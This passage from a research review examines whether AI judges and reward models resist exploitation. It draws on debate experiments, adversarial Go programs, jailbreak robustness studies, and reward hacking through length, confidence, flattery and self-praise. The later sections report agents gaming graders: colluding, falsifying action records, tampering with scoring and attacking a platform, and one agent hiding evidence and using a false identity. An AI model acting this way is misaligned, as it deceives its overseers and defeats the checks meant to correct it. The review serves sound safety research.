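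Rebuttals added nothing in these tests, but they helped in Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge. Training may explain the difference, because the critics in those runs had learned to bluff, which gave the solver false claims to correct.

### Debaters under selection pressure

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n sampling as a cheaper substitute for debate training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after it reads critique c, the ideal solver picks the solution with the largest value of

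min over c of J(a, c),

which is its score after the most damaging critique. A hospital plan that scores 0.9 by itself but 0.3 after the best objection to it would lose to one that scores 0.7 and then 0.6.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop and also reduced exploitation on formal proofs. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but made results worse on the proofs.

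Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better on average than taking one at random. This need not contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic has to train alongside the solver, because a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic only in reinforcement learning, where tricks carry over from one question to the next. Arcadia's estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

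Weak judges may do better with advisers who cooperate than with advisers who oppose each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this format improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered them by about 3% for stronger ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that competition between debaters can work less well than cooperation, and that small amounts of noise in the judge's feedback can cause disproportionate losses in accuracy.

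The effect also varies between judges of similar accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debates about scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### What a critic could add to a value judgment

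A critic could tell the judge that a hospital plan shortens the waiting list mainly by discouraging patients. The judge might have missed this, but could confirm it by following the plan's steps. Hearing objections also brings the judge closer to the true standard, since people who had fully reflected on a plan would have considered the case against it. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break a vague judgment into smaller claims that are easier to check, though they haven't tested this.

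A mathematical solution can be free of flaws, but every serious hospital plan has real costs, so the critic can always find something true to say against it. The judge then has to decide how much the objection matters. Redoing the algebra exposed the false objection to the geometric sequence, but no calculation can settle whether a plan treats patients with too little dignity. A policy might learn to write plans that give the critic little to attack, such as vague or timid ones, instead of plans that people would approve of on reflection.

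If the policy gives no weight to something people care about, its copy may never raise an objection based on it. Kenton and colleagues also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two copies of an already misaligned policy could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate to tasks without clear answers, and suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This test could reveal a critic's tricks that work only on the weaker judge. It would miss errors that both judges share, such as the one that led to full marks for refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

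## Tests of whether stronger systems are harder to fool, in games and classifiers

Improving a judge along with the policy protects against exploitation only if more capable systems are also harder to fool. Researchers can test this in games and classification tasks, where mistakes are easy to identify. They measure how well a system handles ordinary opponents or inputs, and they measure its robustness, which is how well it handles ones optimized to defeat it.

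### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a leading open-source program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The search budget is the number of search steps, called visits, that KataGo makes per move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

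Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent played many games against frozen copies of the program and could query its network, but could not read its parameters. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to block its trick, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. But a second opponent, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring.

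| KataGo's visits per move | Second opponent's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games at 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times the search that was already enough for superhuman play. At that setting, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

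The second opponent needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it loses to human amateurs. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without computer help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

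### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the existing opponent, but after further training, that opponent won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defense and two others against newly trained opponents.

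The developers' defense kept failing as they added more positions. A new opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. Another exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

The second defense was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, the program trained until it could beat the latest opponent, and then a new opponent trained against the improved program. By the end, the program could reliably beat all the earlier opponents, but the last one, trained with about a quarter as much compute as the program, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense had made attacks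 harder.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues built a new program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. The new program played at the level of top humans with enough search. An opponent trained to exploit it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

Most of the successful opponents used variations of this attack. Human players find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn them separately. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into the particular variant that an opponent finds. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo may have only a few deep flaws that enough training could fix, or that there may always be another flaw to find. Nine rounds of the arms race did not settle the question.

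The title of that essay also suggests another interpretation, that a program strong humans can beat isn't really superhuman. If so, the Go results would show a lack of capability, and a truly capable judge might still be safe. But this makes robustness part of the definition of capability, so a developer could not rely on size or ordinary test scores to tell whether a judge is as capable as the policy.

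### Average skill and worst-case skill

The failures in Go are strong evidence that high average skill does not guarantee high worst-case skill, because Go should favor robust play. The programs are far better than people at it, an opponent can make only legal moves, and the programs train by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. KataGo beats human professionals but loses to the opponent trained against it, which in turn loses to amateurs, so no single skill rating can represent all these results.

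*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran this test only once per program.

A policy trained against a frozen judge has much the same advantage as these opponents, because it can make many attempts and whatever works once will probably work again. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, described the problem to podcast host Daniel Filan while discussing earlier work on simulated robots. He said that if someone could give him amnesia after every chess game and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him do something incredibly stupid every time.

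In that earlier work, a goalkeeper learned to fall over and writhe on the ground, which made the kicker miss or even fall over. A goalkeeper that moved at random did not have this effect. The kicker did better when the researchers hid the goalkeeper from it, but it then did terribly against a normal goalkeeper. A judge has the same difficulty, because the text that might mislead it is also the text it has to evaluate.

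### Larger language models

Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and measured how often an attack could make a model misclassify an input it had classified correctly before.

Without special training, larger models were often more robust, but not always. When models judged whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another a fiftieth of its size. Two tasks were closer to what a value judge does because they used human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. In the newer of the two model families, size seemed to improve robustness on the harmlessness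 task but had no clear benefit on the helpfulness task.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power overall because each example took more computation to process. They were also more robust to a slightly different kind of attack, but no model was reliably robust to a very different one.

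Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders needed. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time, but less than twice as much. For example, if attack compute grew with the square root of defense compute, a hundredfold increase in defense would require only a tenfold increase in attack. However, attacks needed more compute relative to defense as models grew. If that trend continues, very large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

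The closest test of judges themselves gives little evidence that larger ones are harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on three reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million preference comparisons. The middle-sized model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

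Other studies disagree about how much size helps. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the failure rate of image classifiers fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But most of the altered images had not been optimized against the classifier being tested, so the result is weaker evidence about a policy that trains against its judge. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that robustness to misleading examples in a prompt generally rose with capacity across 21 language models, though extra depth brought diminishing returns. Models that did the task poorly under normal conditions had almost no robustness, so some competence seems necessary even if it isn't sufficient.

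Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, among the most capable models, scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules. More capable models did slightly better, but the large improvements came from companies' investment in safeguards. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), models with 12 billion and 675 billion parameters failed in every case tested.

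### The attacker's own ability

These comparisons by size don't show whether being more capable than the attacker helps. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, examined more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable models were better attackers, and the attack success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is some of the best evidence for the gap account, in which a judge's safety depends on how its ability compares with the policy's.

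The Go results seem to contradict this, since a weak player repeatedly beat a much stronger one. The difference may lie in how the attacker finds a weakness. The language models imitated human testers, who have to think of something that might work, while the Go attackers could learn from a huge number of games, which reduces the need for general ability. Reinforcement learning against a judge is more like Go in this respect, though a capable policy may also reason about the judge. In the language-model study, attackers that scored well on social science questions did better, which may mean that understanding people helps in persuading a model.

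### More time to think

A model can also use more computing power on each decision by reasoning for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helped two of OpenAI's early reasoning models resist attacks. The tasks included solving arithmetic problems that came with misleading text and answering questions from web pages that contained false instructions. When the rules were clear, more reasoning usually made attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

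More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, such as rules about how much detail an answer on a sensitive subject may contain. Attackers could find requests where even human evaluators disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear rules rather than poor reasoning. They compare the models to judges in a legal system and say their study tests how reliably judges apply clear laws, not how to write them. The standard that a value judge applies is itself unclear. More reasoning might help a value judge notice that a hospital plan contradicts itself, but may not help it work out how people would weigh shorter waits against less personal care.

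Forty human testers also tried to make one of the models break its rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. This improvement gives limited protection against a policy that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts in training. Within most reasoning levels, attacks succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops.

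Later studies mostly confirm that reasoning can help, but with exceptions:

- Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found benefits in smaller open models too, but more reasoning made models less robust when attackers had access to the reasoning steps.
- *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain the difference.
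- Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models. Most resisted pressure better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them.
- In *RedPhys* (2026), turning on reasoning in a 9-billion-parameter model raised the success rate of planted instructions from 54.6% to about 67%.
- *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used language models as judges to detect attacks, and all of them did worse with a modest amount of reasoning than with none.

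These studies tested finished models, but a policy still in training can adapt to a judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues' policies did this when they learned to write refusals that fooled larger judges as well.

### What makes a helper model exploitable

FAR.AI, whose researchers took part in both Go studies, applied this evidence to AI training in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay gives subjective ratings of a main system's ability and motivation to exploit its helper model, such as a judge, under several arrangements.

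| Arrangement | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight by AI-assisted judges, as in debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the main system with separate tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

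A value judge that supplies rewards belongs in the first two rows. Imitation is safer because the main system only has to match a fixed set of examples, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. A system that consults copies of itself, or a policy judged by its own copy, is highly able to exploit those copies because it may have information about their weaknesses.

An optimizer's ability to fool a judge also depends on its access to the judge. It may have only a general idea of how the judge works, or it may be able to submit inputs and see the results, or even read the judge's parameters. Reinforcement learning in effect provides the second kind of access, since the judge scores the optimizer's outputs and the optimizer learns from the scores. Keeping the judge secret may not be enough, because exploits can carry over between systems. Without further training, the second Go opponent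 won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs.

A helper that checks the main system only after training is harder to exploit, because the main system can't learn from its verdicts. But developers may be reluctant to discard an expensive system after one failed check. If they adjust the training and retry until a system passes, they also select for systems that can fool the check.

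FAR.AI notes that the optimizer may be quite simple, since many algorithms that find adversarial inputs are far less complex than the networks they fool. This weakens the case for making the judge as capable as the policy, because even then the training algorithm can find weaknesses in the judge that the policy could never have found on its own.

### How training against a judge differs

The Go opponents could gain only by beating KataGo, and it would have been extremely difficult to do that by becoming the stronger player. But a policy that writes hospital plans can often raise its score by writing better plans. Early in training, this may be easier than misleading the judge, which would fit the initial rise in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Developers can also penalize the policy for moving too far from its original behavior. The comparison with Go therefore becomes closer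 as better plans become harder to find and the penalty allows the policy to change more.

A judge can also learn during training. One critic of FAR.AI's essay argued that the judge only needs to be accurate about what the current policy writes, not resist every possible attack. If people regularly check those outputs and correct the judge, its weaknesses mainly increase the amount of human feedback needed. A co-author of the essay replied that this amount could be enormous if most exploits needed a separate correction. Temporarily rewarding bad behavior might also teach the policy something that later training only hides. FAR.AI suggests returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction, so that the judge only has to resist the same exploit the next time.

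The Go experiments offer some support for updating the judge. Tseng and colleagues needed 18 times as much computing power to find new attacks as to train the program to resist them. A policy in training would do some of this search anyway, and its exploits could become training data for the judge. But someone has to recognize them as exploits, which is much harder with hospital plans than in Go, where the final score makes a defeat obvious.

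## Length, confidence and flattery in training on AI feedback

In ordinary training on AI feedback, where nobody deliberately plants tricks, policies keep exploiting much the same errors. Judges overrate answers that are long, sound certain, flatter the user or praise themselves.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias term includes bias toward length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and self-certification (an answer's claim to be good). The paper treats these biases as entangled, which makes sense because a longer answer has more room for reassurance and self-praise.

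Some developers have the policy score its own answers. These runs are the most natural test of an equally capable judge, because the judge shares every parameter with the policy and changes with it. However, a model may also favor its own writing for reasons unrelated to ability, which complicates the test. In other runs, the judge is a separate model that is similarly capable or stronger.

### Constitutional training

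Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The method has six steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.
2. The same model criticizes its answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt.
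3. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, which gives them a starting policy.
4. This policy writes two answers to each of about 183,000 provocative prompts, and a feedback model picks the better one, again according to a random principle.
5. A preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, learns from those choices and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.
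6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the preference model's scores.

The feedback model was a separate language model, usually one with no training as an assistant, so the judge was roughly a peer of the policy. Bai and colleagues thought early on that AI supervision might keep working if the supervisor stayed aligned and its capability grew in proportion to that of the system it supervised. They had some reason for optimism, because larger models were better at picking the right answer on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and reasoning before answering helped the larger ones further.

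Training for too long still made the policy worse. It became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, and it added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told them that they were worthy exactly as they were and that it was there to listen. Such reassurance suits some conversations, but the policy used it almost regardless of what the person had said.

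The researchers tried several fixes. They reworded the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and they found that drawing on all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one. They also limited how confident the feedback model's verdicts could be, because a model that reasons before choosing usually ends up nearly certain of its choice. In the standard model of preferences, the gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that the first is better, so a 99% verdict trains the preference model toward a gap of about 4.6, and a 60% verdict toward a gap of about 0.4. Limiting verdicts to between 40% and 60% worked better than limiting them to between 20% and 80%. Without a limit, the policy learned more extreme responses.

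Bai and colleagues assessed these fixes mainly by reading outputs, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Softer verdicts reduce how much reward the policy gains by matching the judge's preferences, but they leave those preferences unchanged.

In the same team's earlier work, the judges were crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting models often refused to engage at all. The constitutional models almost never did this. In both cases, the policy overdid what its judge favored.

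### Length

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judge its own answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and scored each three times on a five-point scale. Training then made the answer with the highest average score more likely relative to the one with the lowest. The updated model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

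The judge improved along with the policy, as the matching proposal requires. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it received no more examples of judging. Meanwhile, the average answer more than doubled in length.

Some of the extra text was probably useful. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. GPT-4 may also favor long answers, but the researchers too preferred the later versions when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. However, the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 35.5 to 31.9. Yuan and colleagues left open whether any reward hacking had occurred.

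*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes what happens without a correction as a length explosion, and traces it to the judge's bias. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and changed how it chose the pairs of answers for training. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, every answer that scores at least

(1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min

counts as equally good, and the shortest of them wins. Suppose the scores run from 2.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.1. Then a short answer that scores 4.65 beats a long one that scores 4.8. The losing answer is the longest of those that score 3.0 or less.

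*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports similar growth with a much larger judge, a 34-billion-parameter reward model that scored a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Run | Judge | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | 1,092 at the start, 1,552 after one round, 2,552 after two |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, with length control | The policy itself | 1,943 at the start, 2,003 after four rounds |
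| *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, without a length penalty | A reward model with nearly five times as many parameters | About 5,600 by the third round |

GPT-4's answers averaged about 2,000 characters. The 7-billion-parameter policy's answers were nearly three times as long, partly because of meaningless repetition. A statistical correction for length cut the policy's win rate sharply, to 12%. A length penalty in the training objective kept the answers from growing much. Both this penalty and the rule for choosing pairs work around the judge's bias without making the judge more capable.

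*Meta-Rewarding* also tested whether training the judge helps. In a third role, as meta-judge, the model compared pairs of its own judgments, and it was then trained to judge more like the preferred ones. With length control in both runs, the length-corrected win rate reached 39.4% with this training and 35.5% without it. This supports improving the judge along with the policy, though GPT-4 again decided the wins. The meta-judge shared the judge's bias toward length, so the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

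Length is again a problem in training with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they had a rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The policy met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but did worse on criteria about what to leave out. Conciseness fell much further than accuracy.

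The survey calls the judges' disagreement a clear sign of reward hacking even under strong verification. With such a rubric, adding a sentence can earn points and seldom loses any, no matter how capable the judge is. Some of the criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor. A policy can meet those criteria with a stock disclaimer, much as the constitutional policy had learned to add stock phrases of comfort.

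### Confidence

Reward models also tend to favor answers that state high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found this bias in reward models used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that it leads the trained models to overstate their confidence. It tested two fixes, and both reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy while performance stayed about the same. One added explicit confidence levels to the reward model's training data, so that the reward model could learn when confidence was justified. The other left the reward model unchanged and adjusted each reward during training according to how it compared with a running average of past rewards.

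A preference for confidence can also come from the rules a judge applies. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a method close to the full matching proposal when it trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in 2025. For tasks without an answer key, K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs using rubrics. Moonshot also kept training K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its standards would keep pace with the policy.

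Some rubrics were meant to prevent reward hacking. Answers could not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why they were good. The rubrics also discouraged disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and favored a single clear recommendation. The developers warned that, as a result, the reward might favor assertive answers even when a question was ambiguous. They did not report how often this happened.

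A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. If the rules penalize hedging, a better judge may penalize it more consistently. A hospital plan that correctly stated that nobody knows how many patients will need surgery next year could then lose to one that gave a firm number.

### Flattery and self-praise

Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a judge that was itself trained on both human and AI comparisons. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the effects of optimizing for this judge's scores. During reinforcement learning, the policy came to repeat users' mistakes more often, and its comments on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. But when the researchers used the same judge for best-of-n sampling from another model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often and were less likely to change a factual answer to suit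 the user. The same judge can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on the starting model and the method of optimization.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has revealed. Suppose a city official wrongly tells the policy that evening clinics alone will clear the waiting list, and 30% of its replies initially agree with her. The judge scores each of these replies 0.5 higher than one that corrects her. With a KL penalty of β per nat, the optimal policy's odds of agreeing are exp(0.5/β) times the initial odds.

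If β is 1, the share of replies that agree with her rises to 41%. It reaches 76% if β is 0.25, and 98% if β is 0.1. With half the bias in the judge, the share would be 84% at a β of 0.1 and 98% at 0.05. Halving the judge's bias lets developers halve the penalty for the same amount of flattery, but nearly all replies still become flattering as the penalty gets weaker.

Greater capability doesn't always reduce the bias toward agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. They studied models that answer questions, but developers build judges from the same kinds of models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how a judge can acquire the bias from its data. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward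 model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then amplifies it.

A policy can also learn to praise its own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly included claims to have met the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the user requested. When Qwen3-32B regraded answers containing such claims, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. After 600 training steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so on those prompts the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones. The paper's remedy is to train the policy with a teacher model, on answers the policy writes itself, before reinforcement learning begins.

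Other teams have seen the same tactic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. That team proposed adding criteria that penalize such tricks. Kenton and colleagues' policy used a more extreme version of the tactic when it wrote comments in the judge's name.

The best-known case of flattery involved ratings from users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, though some expert testers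 had thought the model seemed slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the release specifically measured sycophancy. Because people's ratings were part of the reward, the episode is weak evidence about AI judges, but it suggests that replacing AI judges with ordinary users would not remove the incentive to flatter.

### One model as writer and judge

A policy can exploit a judge without further training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote and evaluated essays, with a different prompt for each role. The writer revised each essay in response to the evaluator's feedback, and the model's parameters never changed. As the revisions continued, the evaluator's scores diverged from those of people using the same criteria. The same problem might arise if a city had one copy of a model repeatedly revise a hospital plan to satisfy another.

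Models also overrate their own work after a single attempt. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated how likely they were to have completed a task. In the worst case, Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but it had succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to give the most realistic estimates, though they were still too high. Since the agents and their judges were equally capable, a difference in capability can't explain why the estimates changed with how the agents were asked.

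Repeated self-judging sometimes makes a model worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained a model on preferences implied by its own earlier training and compared this with using a language-model judge. With the judge, the length-corrected win rate of a model that started from Llama 3 rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The paper's own method also did worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed. The decline could mean that the model exploited its judge, or that it overfit to a narrow set of examples.

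Some results are more encouraging. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to propose improvements to machine-learning systems. In one experiment, the only reward came from a frozen judge of the same size, which predicted whether each idea would work. The judge voted several times on each idea, and the policy earned +1 if most votes predicted an improvement and −1 otherwise. The policy improved on some tasks, most clearly one that involved generating graphs. Taking more votes also helped on some tasks, and the researchers settled on 16.

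This judge was trained specifically to evaluate such ideas, and the runs that tested the number of votes lasted only 40 steps. More votes reduce noise but don't remove a bias that every vote shares. The experiment suggests that a judge the same size as the policy can be useful for a short time, before the policy has had much chance to find the judge's weaknesses.

### Agents that study how they are graded

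A policy can learn to write long answers without representing what the judge rewards. By 2026, some agents were deliberately investigating how their work would be graded. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident during a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity test in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible.

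About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that a model would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The agents then looked for ways to fool this imagined judge. They tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into, alter the records of their actions, and tamper with the grading. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of their actions, always on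 a small scale. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze the data.

The test used existing models, so the agents were not learning from the grader's scores. Their behavior is closer to what Turner feared, a policy that thinks about its evaluator and searches for the evaluator's mistakes. The prospect of a judge kept the agents from simply relying on the flags they had worked out, but it also led them to put their effort into deceiving the judge.

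Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and set out the informed oversight problem, gave a similar explanation in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as explaining that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. The concern is that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading.

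His example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence and posed as a user under a second identity to persuade them that the request was reasonable. The example shows how far an agent may go to win approval, but because the reviewers were human, it doesn't show how well an AI judge would have resisted the agent.

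### Why these reports can't isolate the judge's capability

Policies have exploited judges that were copies of themselves, peers and larger models, so using a judge at least as large as the policy isn't enough to prevent exploitation. It is much harder to tell how much a more capable judge would have helped, because the runs in the table on length differ in policy, training data and number of rounds as well as in judge. The longest answers came from the run whose judge was larger than its policy, but this doesn't show that larger judges encourage longer answers.

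The standard a judge applies may also cause exploitation. *CARE* (2026) attributes exploitation in rubric training to flawed criteria and to rubrics that don't cover a new trick. It compares a suspicious answer with a better one that got a similar score, then rewrites the faulty criterion or adds a new one while training continues. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins. If such repairs work with the same judge, the rubric at least partly caused the original failure. But a more capable judge might also have noticed that an answer met the criteria without being any good, so a successful repair doesn't rule out limited capability as a cause.

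Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke alongside Christiano in Toronto, blamed the difference in ability, comparing people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. The concern about rewarding high scores doesn't depend on such a difference, because a policy can learn to please a judge as capable as itself. The incidents described there fit either explanation, and both could be correct.

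Published reports also give an uneven picture of which errors policies exploit. Length is easy to measure, and anyone who reads a few answers will notice repeated compliments, so developers can correct these habits and report the fix. If a policy learned to write hospital plans that slightly understated how many patients would give up on treatment, nobody might notice. A more capable judge could remove the obvious habits and leave the subtle ones, and most of these reports would count that as success.

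A direct test would repeat a self-judging run with the same starting policy, prompts and number of rounds, but replace the judge with a more capable one. People who didn't know which judge had been used would then assess the answers, including their factual accuracy. None of these reports includes that comparison.

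## Studies of judgment where there is no answer key

A direct test of that kind relies on people to recognize the better answers, and training a model can make people worse at judging its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward imitates human approval.

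### People as judges

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when people were wrong. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a second policy of about the same size wrote programs.

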